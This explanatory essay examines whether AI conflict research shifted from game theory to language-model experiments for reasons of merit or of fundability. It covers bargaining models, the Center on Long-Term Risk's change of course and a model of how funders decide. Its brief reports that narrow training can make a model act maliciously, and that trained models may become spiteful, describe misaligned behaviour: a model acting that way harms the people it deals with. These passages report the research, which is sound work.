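# Incentives and Merit in the Turn from Theory to Experiments in AI Conflict Research

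## What is the disagreement about theory and experiments in AI conflict research?

AI conflict occurs when AI systems with different goals end up worse off because they fail to reach an agreement that all of them would have preferred. For example, a system might carry out a threat it has made, or a negotiation might collapse and leave everyone poorer. Research on AI conflict is part of multi-agent safety, which deals with risks that arise from the interaction of several AI systems. Making each system do what its owner wants would not remove these risks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that owners with diverging interests can still come into conflict through well-aligned agents.

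AI conflict research began largely as game theory and conceptual analysis, and much of it now consists of experiments on language models. People disagree about whether experiments grew because researchers learn more from them about the systems that will exist, or because they are easier to publish, measure, staff and fund. Most of the open argument on this point concerns AI safety as a whole, and it applies only partly to the much smaller field of AI conflict.

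### Where the field came from

Two documents from 2020 set many of the questions. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that studies worst-case outcomes of AI, including conflict. Clifton described much of the agenda as theoretical and asked whether and how such research would ever translate into AI governance. In one of the agenda's six parts, Clifton proposed work with the machine-learning systems of the day.

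Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) approached the subject from machine learning in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Most of them worked at DeepMind, and they described themselves as immersed in the achievements of deep learning. They too wanted theory, including a unified vocabulary for problems of cooperation, but they also asked for training environments where cooperative skills could be learned and measured.

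The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, has a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures. Dafoe and Clifton are both trustees of CAIF, and Clifton is also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, so some of the people who framed the research questions now help decide which work on them is funded. CAIF's first technical report, written by Hammond and more than 40 co-authors in 2025, is more empirical than Clifton's agenda. It aims to ground each risk, where possible, in real events, earlier research or new experiments, and several of its thirteen case studies involve language models. The report describes many of the existing results on credible commitment and mutual transparency as "still very much theoretical".

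### A prize and two threats

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, act for different owners and must divide a prize. Each can either hold back or demand nearly everything and threaten damage if the other refuses. If both hold back, they split the prize evenly and each gets a payoff of zero. The payoffs below are Clifton's for the game of Chicken, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B demands |
|---|---|---|
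| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A demands** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An agent that demands alone gains 1 at the other's expense. If both demand, both carry out their threats and each loses 10. This is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. The agents compete over the prize, but neither wants both to demand. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of such a game in which at least one party could do better without another doing worse. In the table, only the outcome where both demand qualifies. Their definition covers the exhaustion of a shared fishery as well as war.

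An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. "A demands, B holds back" is an equilibrium, because B would drop from −1 to −10 by demanding as well. "B demands, A holds back" is an equilibrium for the same reason. The even split is not, because either agent could gain 1 by demanding instead. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. If B demands with probability *q*, A expects −*q* from holding back and 1 − 11*q* from demanding, and these are equal when *q* is 1/10. Each agent then demands one time in ten, both demand one time in a hundred, and each expects −0.1, which is worse for both than the even split.

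The mathematics so far does not determine which equilibrium the agents will play. If A plays its part in the equilibrium that favours A, and B plays its part in the one that favours B, they collide.

Threats can also fail because B may think A is bluffing, since carrying out a threat would leave A worse off and could not undo B's refusal. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others can verify will be carried out. The traditional example is the driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If A does this first and B sees it, B's best reply is to swerve. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, but if both commit before noticing the other's commitment, they get −10 each. Clifton calls this a commitment race.

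AI systems might be able to inspect one another's code. An agent that can see its rival's preparations may stop in time, but transparency also makes early commitment more attractive, because a commitment is only worth making if the other side can see it. Clifton raises both possibilities and leaves open whether transparency helps.

To explain why capable agents might fail to negotiate their way out of conflict, Clifton takes the standard answer from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states go to war. Each side may have private information, for instance about its own strength, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or the sides may be unable to bind themselves to a settlement. Fearon also considered stakes that cannot be divided, but Clifton thinks this matters less, because two countries that agree on their chances of winning could draw lots with those odds and avoid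 the losses of war.

### The same problem, studied twice

Theoretical work mainly produces definitions, models, proofs or conceptual arguments. Clifton sketches an example for the game above. Each agent makes a milder commitment, to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. The split gives each agent more than it would expect from the randomised equilibrium. If both agents use the same rule for choosing the split, each prefers this commitment to the original game, and neither has to carry out its threat.

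Clifton then says where the idea breaks. Agents with different rules for a fair split, or slightly different estimates of the payoffs, will propose different deals and collide anyway. The next task for a theorist is to find a procedure that survives such disagreement. (Safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off however they would have bargained before, are one line of attack.)

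The sketch takes a page, but the general version might take years or turn out to have no solution, and it is hard to know which at the start. An outsider can get someone to check the algebra, but will find it much harder to judge whether the model was worth building, whether agents of that sort will ever exist, and whether assuming a shared rule is a harmless simplification or removes the problem entirely.

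Empirical work mainly produces measurements of, or experiments on, existing systems, here mostly language models. An experimenter could describe the prize and the threats to two models in plain words, let them exchange messages, and run the game several hundred times while varying the size of the loss, the choice of model, or whether each side can see the other's commitments. This gives a collision rate with an error bar, which the experimenter can compare with the one in a hundred that the randomised equilibrium predicts. The theory is useful for this comparison even if nobody believes it.

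A small study like this could plausibly be finished within weeks or months. A reader who knows no bargaining theory can still ask how many runs there were, whether the wording of the prompt drove the result, and whether the result replicates. Such a reader will find it harder to judge external validity, meaning how far the result holds outside the conditions of the experiment. A model may not respond to losing ten points in a prompt as it would to a real loss, and next year's model may bargain differently.

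These differences matter when a funder has to approve a plan. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 joint funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is for projects lasting one to two years, and one criterion is whether the milestones are well defined and achievable in that time. An experimenter can meet this criterion by promising a set of runs on a set of models. Meeting it is harder for a theorist, who can either propose to work on the general bargaining problem or choose a part of it that looks provable but may not be the part that matters.

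### Two explanations for the growth of experiments

On the merit account, experiments became more common because researchers learn more from them than from theory about the systems that will exist. Clifton made this case cautiously in 2020. He expected very advanced AI to have quite different architectures from the AI of the time, but thought some features of deep learning might persist. He also thought experiments could lay the groundwork for later research even if those features did not persist. The case is stronger now that companies deploy language models as agents.

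A more specific reason to want data is also that game theory usually assumes rational agents, and trained systems may not be rational. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. People regularly refuse unfair offers, even though refusing leaves both players with nothing. Clifton asked whether agents that learn alongside one another would acquire similar habits, a question that can't be answered with a theorem.

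*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* applies the merit account to AI safety as a whole. It argues that basically all progress in deep learning has come from empirical work, often through hacks and intuitions, and that aligning such systems would probably go the same way. This argument is weaker when applied to conflict, because whether two agents with incompatible commitments end up in conflict depends partly on the structure of their situation, and past success in tuning neural networks is little evidence about that.

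On the incentive account, experiments grew because they are easier to publish, measure, staff and fund, and they would have grown for that reason even if the theoretical questions mattered just as much. This account relies on the idea of legibility, which is how easily an outsider, such as a funder, reviewer or employer, can judge whether a piece of work is good. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies the word to problems rather than pieces of work. He argues that a safety problem that is obscure to company leaders and policymakers is likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected. Dai is writing about AI safety in general, so applying his argument to AI conflict requires the further assumption that the theoretical questions about conflict are among the obscure ones. This seems likely for something like commitment races.

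A related idea is the streetlight effect, which means working on a question because it is easy to study rather than because its answer matters most. The name comes from a story, retold in Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth applies the idea to alignment research as a whole, but Dafoe and colleagues had earlier described a similar pattern much closer to AI conflict. They noted that machine-learning researchers had put a great deal of effort into games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, although most strategic situations leave some room for cooperation. These games received roughly 10 to 15 percent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2 percent in economics papers. Computers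 can efficiently find solutions to two-player zero-sum games, and those solutions come with worst-case guarantees. Dafoe and colleagues suggested that this tractability may explain the attention.

That example is mixed evidence for the incentive account. Those games were attractive partly because their mathematics was convenient, so theorists too can be drawn to problems that are easy to study. The work was also useful, since research on poker produced an algorithm that others later used to improve play in mixed-motive games.

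Both accounts can be true. Experiments that other people can rerun are convenient to judge, and rerunning them can reveal errors, so a reviewer may have a good scientific reason to prefer them. One commenter on Dai's essay similarly suggested that legibility might correlate quite well with real importance and that many neglected problems might be neglected for good reason. So even if experiments are easier to judge, they did not necessarily win unfairly. The accounts differ on important questions that are hard to check, such as what an agent should commit to before it meets a counterpart with a different idea of fairness.

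Theory and experiment are also less separate than the argument implies. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error alongside one another, has always mixed the two. Clifton sketched a scheme in which two agents agree on a formula for weighing their interests, adopt the policies that score best on it, and switch to punishment if one catches the other deviating. A short argument shows that this is an equilibrium when each agent can see everything the other does and the punishment is severe enough. Clifton left open how quickly cooperation decays as the agents observe less of each other's behaviour, and experiments with trained agents are a natural way to study that. Opponent-shaping, where an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other one learns, also combines derivations with experiments, although Hammond and colleagues reported in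 2025 that it had worked only with fairly simple agents and had not yet carried over to language models.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has long used both theory and experiments. Its *Priority areas* page, which dates from 2020, named game theory and machine learning as tools for its work on cooperation failure. The more recent *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* concerns an idea from game theory, and the first of its three workstreams tests current models for commitments and patterns of reasoning that might rule out such improvements.

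## Has research on AI conflict moved from theory to experiments?

Experiments on language models make up a much larger share of research on AI conflict than they did in 2020. It is harder to tell whether people are doing less theory. The data that span the longest period cover AI safety as a whole, and the staffing estimate for multi-agent theory is a rough guess about a single year. The most detailed record comes from one small charity, CLR, and is the only one that shows an organisation changing what it works on.

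### AI safety as a whole

A 2026 dataset covers 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as papers, grants, new laws and the founding of institutes. The compiler assigned each event to a research direction and grouped the directions into families. The "foundations and strategy" family contains broad reasoning about global risks, the mathematics of idealised agents, forecasting, and research on how machines could learn human values. Its share of events fell from 67 percent in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. The share for technical safety, which includes evaluations and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), rose to about 60 percent.

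The fall in the share of foundational events from 67 to 6 percent is less dramatic than it sounds. The first period has only nine events, six of them foundational. All five events before 2013 are foundings of organisations, including DeepMind, which is almost no evidence of how much theory anyone wrote. The last period has 82 events, excluding grants and other payments. If the 6 percent refers to those, about five were foundational, so the number hardly changed, from six in nine years to about five in two and a half.

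The counts also depend on how thoroughly the compiler searched. The compiler used primary sources to cover recent years in far more detail than early ones, and warns that the totals measure what was collected, not what happened. A research direction may also have few recent entries in the event log even though people are still working on it. Research on idealised agents has one late entry, from 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered it, gave up technical research for communications and policy. Papers on the subject still appear, and it has received more grant money than their number would predict, although a keyword search probably misses older papers because the label "agent foundations" is newer than the research.

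All of this is only background for AI conflict. Governance, interpretability and evaluations have the most entries in the last period, and all three could have grown just as fast even if no bargaining theorist had changed jobs.

### Staffing and papers in multi-agent work

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links from the year to November 2025 into about 70 research agendas, and includes guesses at how many people work on many of them. The agenda nearest to AI conflict theory is *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, which covers attempts to use or adapt game theory to predict how AI agents will behave together. The guess for this agenda is 10 full-time equivalents, compared with 10 to 50 for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models. The guess for "iterative alignment", which means nudging models by optimising their output,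 is more than 500.

The figure of 500 is a poor comparison. Arb Research qualified it with "in some sense", and it mostly counts teams at AI companies that turn a raw model into a product, most of whom would have jobs even if nobody worried about safety. Unlearning is a fairer comparison, and the low end of its range is also 10. Neither is a figure for experiments on conflict. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in almost all of the subject matter.

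A neighbouring agenda, *Aligning what?*, has an estimated 5 to 10 full-time equivalents. Its outputs are mostly essays and conceptual pieces, on topics such as whether markets and cultures can be aligned or misaligned. Several people appear under both headings, so adding the two estimates would probably count some of them twice.

The eleven outputs listed under the theory heading are more informative than the headcount. Four are experiments on language models: how they compete for an audience, how conventions form in a population of them, how they play strategically, and whether communication helps them cooperate. Three are formal theory, on agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs, programs that decide what to do by simulating each other, and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The other four are reports, essays and position papers, including the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

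About seven of the eleven entries are theoretical, counting conceptual argument as theory. The rest, more than a third of a list headed "theory", are experiments. The 10 full-time equivalents therefore probably include people who spend much of their time running language models, and the number working on the mathematics of AI conflict may be well below 10.

On the other hand, the review is likely to miss theory. Arb Research write that they try to include early and illegible work but "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about. Part of the reason is how they searched, which they describe in their *Methodology*. They looked for preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, then added the papers of about 120 safety researchers and posts from two online forums. A paper on bargaining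 that uses none of those terms is included only if its author is on the list or somebody linked to it. The small amount of theory in the review is therefore at least partly a result of the search method.

The review can't show a trend either, because its section on multi-agent work was new in 2025 and there is no earlier estimate to compare with the 10. The total number of links is also a poor measure of growth. It rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800, which Arb Research attributes both to a more thorough search and to growth in the field.

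In 2026 a small team had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), excluding NeurIPS 2026. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Of the safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, but only 45 (less than 2 percent) are on multi-agent safety and 27 on agent foundations.

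This shows how small multi-agent safety is at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but not how it divides between theory and experiment. These conferences are also the wrong place to look for bargaining theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications* page lists formal papers on commitment and bargaining at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, at the general AI conference AAAI, and in the journal *Theory and Decision*. A count limited to the first three conferences would miss those papers no matter how much theory was published that year.

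In the same count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers outside the established safety organisations, and it seems unlikely that many of them gave up game theory to work on safety.

Something similar may have happened with research on interacting language models. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a shift of attention from single models to systems of models that cooperate, compete or do both. They call the research fragmented and say it "lacks a unifying theoretical foundation". To address this, they sort existing studies by the standard elements of a game, which are players, strategies, payoffs and information. Their description fits a field in which experiments have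 accumulated faster than the theory to organise them, though survey writers have a reason to call their field disorganised, and much of this research aims to improve performance rather than safety.

### How the Center on Long-Term Risk changed course

CLR is worth following in detail because it had a theory programme to move away from. It studies s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and for years it treated conflict between AI systems as one of the main ways such suffering could come about.

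Much of its early work was mathematical. In 2018 Caspar Oesterheld studied games in which each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's source code before acting. Such programs can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but the known ones were either fragile or took too much computation to run, so Oesterheld proposed a simpler and more robust one. In 2022 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, then CLR's executive director, extended this work to private information, one of Fearon's explanations for war. In their model an agent can make a conditional commitment to reveal what it knows. They proved that this can sometimes produce full cooperation where an unconditional promise to reveal everything can't.

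CLR also ran experiments in this period, long before it turned to language models. In 2020 Clifton and Maxime Riché built learning agents based on Clifton's scheme of agreed cooperation backed by punishment. A year later Julian Stastny and colleagues showed that standard algorithms for learning cooperation tend to fail when there are several cooperative outcomes and the agents prefer different ones. They then built agents that could adapt to more than one norm. This increased cooperation, but some failures remained because an agent that is more willing to adapt is also easier to exploit. These experiments grew directly out of the bargaining theory, whereas CLR's later work on language models changed the subject as well as the method.

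Before that change, a funding shortfall left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) with a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022, according to its *Transparency* page. Then in June 2024, Mia Taylor published a *Measurement Research Agenda* for CLR, still motivated mainly by concern about the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. CLR now marks the agenda as superseded, but it shows that the interest in measurement preceded the formal change of plan.

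In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) committed most of its research effort to an "externally legible empirical agenda" using language models. The charity gave two reasons: the research should build expertise relevant to s-risks, and it should create opportunities to work with leading AI companies and the wider safety community. CLR thought that many of the promising technical interventions would have to go through those groups and government AI safety institutes. By the end of the year, it aimed to be known as a leader in one relevant area of research.

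CLR had three candidates for that area: how models develop personas, meaning fairly stable characters or sets of preferences; how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations; and how to get AI assistants to contribute to conceptual and strategic research. It said it would choose according to tractability, fit with its team and opportunities for outside collaboration.

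This is a very clear example of legibility influencing what an organisation works on. But CLR wanted to be legible to potential collaborators, and the plan doesn't mention donors. If preventing conflict depends on what AI companies do, a charity has a problem when those companies can't follow its work, however good its theorems are. The earlier shortfall makes a financial motive plausible, but CLR's stated reasons aren't evidence for one.

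CLR's reasons don't quite fit the merit account either. CLR saw some scientific value in the candidates, and thought, for example, that measuring how AI systems negotiate could help people understand the risk of conflict. But it called the whole programme "capacity-building research" and argued for making it the main effort on the grounds of skills, relationships and reputation. It did not argue that experiments would teach it more about conflict than further theory would. Its criteria for the final choice also left out the importance of the question, though CLR had presumably considered that when drawing up the shortlist.

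New leadership may also have mattered. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook and Taylor took over as managing director and research director. Taylor had written the measurement agenda, so the move to experiments should not be attributed entirely to outside incentives. Taylor left in August, while Cook stayed on and Niels Warncke led the empirical research. The persona work continued, so it did not depend on one person.

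### From conflict to personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to work on personas. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists among that year's results CLR's part in the discovery that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave maliciously elsewhere. CLR staff also led work on a simple training technique that reduces this effect. OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on the research, and *Nature* published a version of the original finding in 2026. This was a success by the goals of the 2025 plan, which were reputation and collaboration.

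Most of CLR's experimental work is not research on AI conflict, though. A study of how training changes one model's character involves no second agent, bargaining or threat. CLR considered studying long interactions between models, which did involve those things, but passed it over. CLR is therefore only a partial example of conflict research turning from theory to experiments.

Spite still provides a connection. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about personas that want others to suffer, and the announcement of its summer 2026 fellowship names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as traits of interest. The game of Chicken from the previous section shows why spite matters for conflict. Suppose B is going to demand. A normal A gets −1 by holding back and −10 by demanding. Now suppose that A also gains half a point for every point B loses, and loses half a point for every point B gains.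 Holding back is then worth −1.5 to A and demanding is worth −5, so the advantage of holding back shrinks from 9 to 3.5. If the half point is raised above about 0.82, A prefers the collision, and a better bargaining procedure won't change that.

So a theorist who assumes that both sides prefer to avoid conflict needs to know whether trained models will have that preference, which is a question about propensities, meaning what models tend to do. In unpublished work funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, CLR researchers investigated whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful more generally. This work is much closer to the original subject than the work on insecure code.

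CLR's hiring plan for 2026 also favoured experiments. CLR wanted to raise $400,000, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers for the persona work and one conceptual researcher for "strategic readiness", the study of when and how to intervene against s-risks without making things worse. None of these posts was for bargaining theory, although CLR intended to keep working on SPIs and to turn its ideas into concrete requests to AI companies.

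### Theory that now includes tests

Work on SPIs also changed, but in a different way. In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), people outside the organisation told it that clarifying the underlying concepts and testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour were particularly important. CLR included both in the agenda it published in April, along with a plan to prepare for AI-assisted research.

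The tests are meant to catch specific mistakes a model might make, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or misjudging whether an arrangement is an SPI even when given a clear definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it doesn't know how well results from current systems will carry over to later ones. If the tests are less informative than it hopes, it plans to put more effort into the other two parts of the agenda.

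This kind of experiment can't easily replace theory, because a researcher can mark a model's reasoning about SPIs as wrong only where somebody has already worked out the right answer. CLR therefore limits the tests to clear failures and leaves contested questions to the conceptual part of the agenda. One such question is whether agents would still choose SPIs if one of them could announce its commitment first. The published results assume that they commit independently of each other.

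This agenda includes evaluations, but classifying it as experimental would be misleading, as would classifying CLR's agents of 2020 and 2021 as pure theory. CLR added measurements to a theoretical programme on SPIs. It also started a new programme on personas, which was empirical from the beginning and soon became the larger of the two.

### Less theory, or more of everything else?

A direct answer would need counts of the people working on conflict theory in 2020 and now, and Arb Research's estimate only approximates the current count. For the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) alone, published work can serve as a substitute. CLR's *Research* page lists 140 outputs since 2009, and the table sorts those from 2020 onwards by subject. Some entries have no subject label, so classifying them took some judgement, and a one-page post counts the same as a journal article.

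| Year | All outputs | Bargaining, conflict and multi-agent systems | Model personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

CLR's work on conflict fell from six outputs to two in 2023, before it had published anything on personas. This timing doesn't fit well with a simple account in which experiments displaced theory. CLR's total output also fell that year, from nine to five. The most obvious explanation is that year's funding shortfall, although the table can't confirm it.

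Conflict work at CLR then recovered in 2026, a year when CLR also published more on personas than ever before. By this crude measure, CLR produced as many conflict outputs in 2026 as in 2022, but their share of its total output fell from two thirds to two fifths.

CLR is writing about conflict again as often as it did in 2022, but it is publishing fewer finished formal results. Its six outputs in 2026 are the SPI agenda, a set of plans for 2027, a guide to running the tests, and three posts that work through problems in bargaining theory. The six from 2022 included two conference papers with formal models, one on revealing private information and one on how altruism or spite could evolve.

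Some of the formal work now comes from people outside CLR's core team. Nathaniel Sauerberg, whom CLR describes as an external mentor, wrote a 2025 paper on SPIs with Oesterheld, who is also an author of the paper on simulating programs in Arb Research's list. Counting only CLR's own output can therefore overstate the decline across the field. But two of the three formal papers in that list share an author, which suggests that few people do this kind of work.

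CLR seems to regard the shortage of people as the main constraint. In its mid-2026 update, it wrote that progress on SPIs was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". Of the eight fellows who joined that summer, six were working on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader strategy. CLR had also scheduled a four-week course on SPIs for August, partly to find people to hire.

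## Why can easily judged research win funding when it is no more valuable?

A funder whose only aim is to fund the most valuable research can end up funding mostly experiments, even if theory is just as valuable on average. This can happen without any prejudice against theory if the funder is selective and finds theory harder to judge.

### A funder without prejudice

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals for experiments on AI conflict and 1,000 for theory. Each project has a true value that nobody can observe. The values follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve) in both fields, with mean 0 and variance 1. A value of 0 means an average project, not a worthless one, and about one project in six has a value of 1 or more.

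The funder reads each proposal and forms an impression of its value, equal to the true value plus a random error. The error has variance 0.25 for experiments and 4 for theory, so a typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.5 for experiments and 2 for theory. These numbers are invented, with a large gap between them to make the effect easy to see.

When a proposal looks brilliant, a sensible funder discounts that impression, because some of it is probably error in the proposal's favor, especially in a field where errors are large. The best estimate of a project's value is the impression divided by 1 plus the error variance, which means dividing by 1.25 for experiments and by 5 for theory. An impression of 2.5 therefore becomes an estimate of 2 for an experiment but only 0.5 for theory.

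Suppose the funder supports every project with an estimated value of at least 1. An experiment then needs an impression of 1.25 to qualify, and a theory project needs 5. Impressions of theory vary more, but this only partly offsets the higher threshold. An experiment's impression must be 1.12 standard deviations above the average for experiments, and a theory project's must be 2.24 above the average for theory. About 13 percent of experiments and 1.3 percent of theory projects qualify, so the funder supports about 132 experiments and 13 theory projects.

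Few of the best theory projects pass. Each field has about 23 projects with a true value of 2 or more. An experiment worth exactly 2 has a 93 percent chance of passing, because it fails only if the funder underrates it by more than 0.75. A theory project worth exactly 2 has a 7 percent chance, because the funder must overrate it by at least 3.

The funder's choice is reasonable given what it knows, because it would expect to lose value if it swapped one of its experiments for a theory project it had rejected. Economists call the same effect statistical discrimination when an employer chooses among applicants from two equally able groups and finds one group harder to assess.

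How far the funder tilts towards experiments depends on how selective it is:

| Lowest estimated value the funder accepts | Experiments accepted | Theory accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 87% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 13% |
| 1 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.04% |

When the bar is below the average, the funder favours theory instead. It doesn't trust its impressions of theory enough to move its estimates far from the average of zero, so few of them reach 1 and few fall below −1. A generous funder that rejects only what it is confident is bad will therefore accept more theory than experiments. The bar rises when more people apply for the same money, so a funder could move towards experiments without changing its mind about theory.

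### A misleading track record

Suppose the funder later learns the true value of everything it funded. Its experiments are worth 1.45 on average and its theory projects 1.16. The two pools of proposals had the same distribution of true value, so this gap is not evidence that experiments are better. It arises because estimates for theory rarely get far above the funding bar, so most funded theory projects only just cleared it.

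The funder might now conclude that theory proposals are worth 0.29 less than experiments on average, and mark them down by that amount. A theory project would then need an impression of about 6.2 instead of 5, and the share accepted would fall from 1.3 to 0.3 percent. A very careful funder could notice the error, because the theory projects that were still accepted would average about 1.37, which is better than it now expects. But there would be few of these projects, and they would still do worse on average than the experiments.

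A fairer test would compare only the projects that the funder nearly rejected, which in this example are worth about 1 in both fields. Even that comparison would be hard in practice, because the value of a theory project is often still disputed years after the grant ends.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends on theory projects varying in value no more than experiments do. People often defend theory as a long shot, which implies that most of it achieves little and some of it matters enormously. Suppose the true values of theory projects have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, with the same average and the same errors as before. A strong impression is then better evidence that a theory project is valuable, so the funder accepts 24 percent of theory projects, compared with 13 percent of experiments. Theory can therefore be hard to judge and still do well if the differences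 in value between projects are large enough relative to the errors in judging them.

In the model, the funder also gets only one reading of each proposal. If errors are independent, sixteen readers of a theory proposal could together judge it as accurately as one reader judges an experiment. Adding readers wouldn't help with errors they all share. For example, nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will be able to inspect each other's code, so a panel of sixteen may be as wrong as a single reader about a paper that assumes this ability.

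Someone who could write either kind of proposal is ten times as likely to win funding with an experiment, so some researchers will switch to experiments. The two pools of proposals would then no longer be equal. Theory might lose its most adaptable people or keep only those with an unusually good idea, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Finally, a real funder doesn't have to consider each project in isolation. It could reserve money for theory, or fund some theoretical work to learn how to judge it better.

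### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Funding also affects what researchers do with their time once they have a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some much better than others. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the narrow skills tested.

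In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the employer sees noisy signals of the results. Pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on those signals. The worker dislikes risk, so noisy signals make bonuses expensive because the employer has to compensate the worker for an uncertain income. Most of the results concern a worker for whom the burden of work depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided.

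Suppose a researcher can run experiments, which the employer can count, or work on a bargaining theorem, which the employer can't assess at all, and finds an hour of either equally demanding. If experiments earn even a small bonus, a researcher who cares only about pay will give up the theorem entirely, because time spent on it earns nothing. A larger bonus makes the researcher work harder, but all the extra work goes into experiments.

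With a fixed salary, the researcher has no financial reason to prefer either task, and so may be willing to divide the time as the employer would like. As long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and the employer badly needs the theorem, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus scheme, even though experiments are easy to measure and the researcher would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete with it for attention.

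As another remedy, they suggested separating the tasks. Even if two workers are equally suited to both kinds of work, an employer should give one the work that is easiest to measure, with stronger incentives, and give the other everything else. In AI conflict research, this would mean hiring some people as theorists and judging them loosely, while holding experimenters to clear targets. But some of CLR's early experiments came directly out of its bargaining theory, and people with separate jobs might not have thought of them.

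Rewards for measurable work need not have drawn people away from theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that fixed wages are common partly because sensible employers already avoid rewarding only what they can measure. Many researchers also care which questions they work on, and someone who thinks commitment races could be catastrophic may accept lower pay to study them.

The result is more worrying when no single employer controls the rewards. A theorist with a secure salary may still need publications to get their next job and a good reputation with the people who award grants. A charity that pays its staff a flat wage can't remove those rewards for measurable work.

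### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

There is some good evidence on how reviewers judge unusual proposals, although it comes from medicine. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease, and 142 accomplished researchers from the school each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and had no contact with each other while scoring them.

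Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by having a trained librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then checking how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a very large database of life sciences research. In their main estimate, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for the applicants' publication records and other features of the proposals. However, a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

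This analysis used 689 of the scores, because the researchers had detailed records only for applicants from the host university. They could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so the novelty result depends on their statistical adjustments. They also acknowledged that very novel projects might really be worse on average.

The penalty for novel proposals is separate from the problem in the funding model, where theory is harder to judge but the funder is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. If novel medical proposals were only harder to judge, we would expect reviewers to disagree about them more but give them about the same average score. Boudreau and colleagues found a lower average score and no extra disagreement. They think reviewers misunderstood ideas that didn't fit what they already knew. If reviewers do the same with theory, it would face this penalty as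 well as the disadvantage in the model.

Another result from the same experiment makes the model less alarming. Differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores. In the model, differences in true value explain 80 percent of the variation in the funder's impressions of experiments and 20 percent for theory. So one reviewer's score for a medical proposal, in a field with plenty of experimental work, was closer in reliability to the funder's impression of theory than to its impression of experiments.

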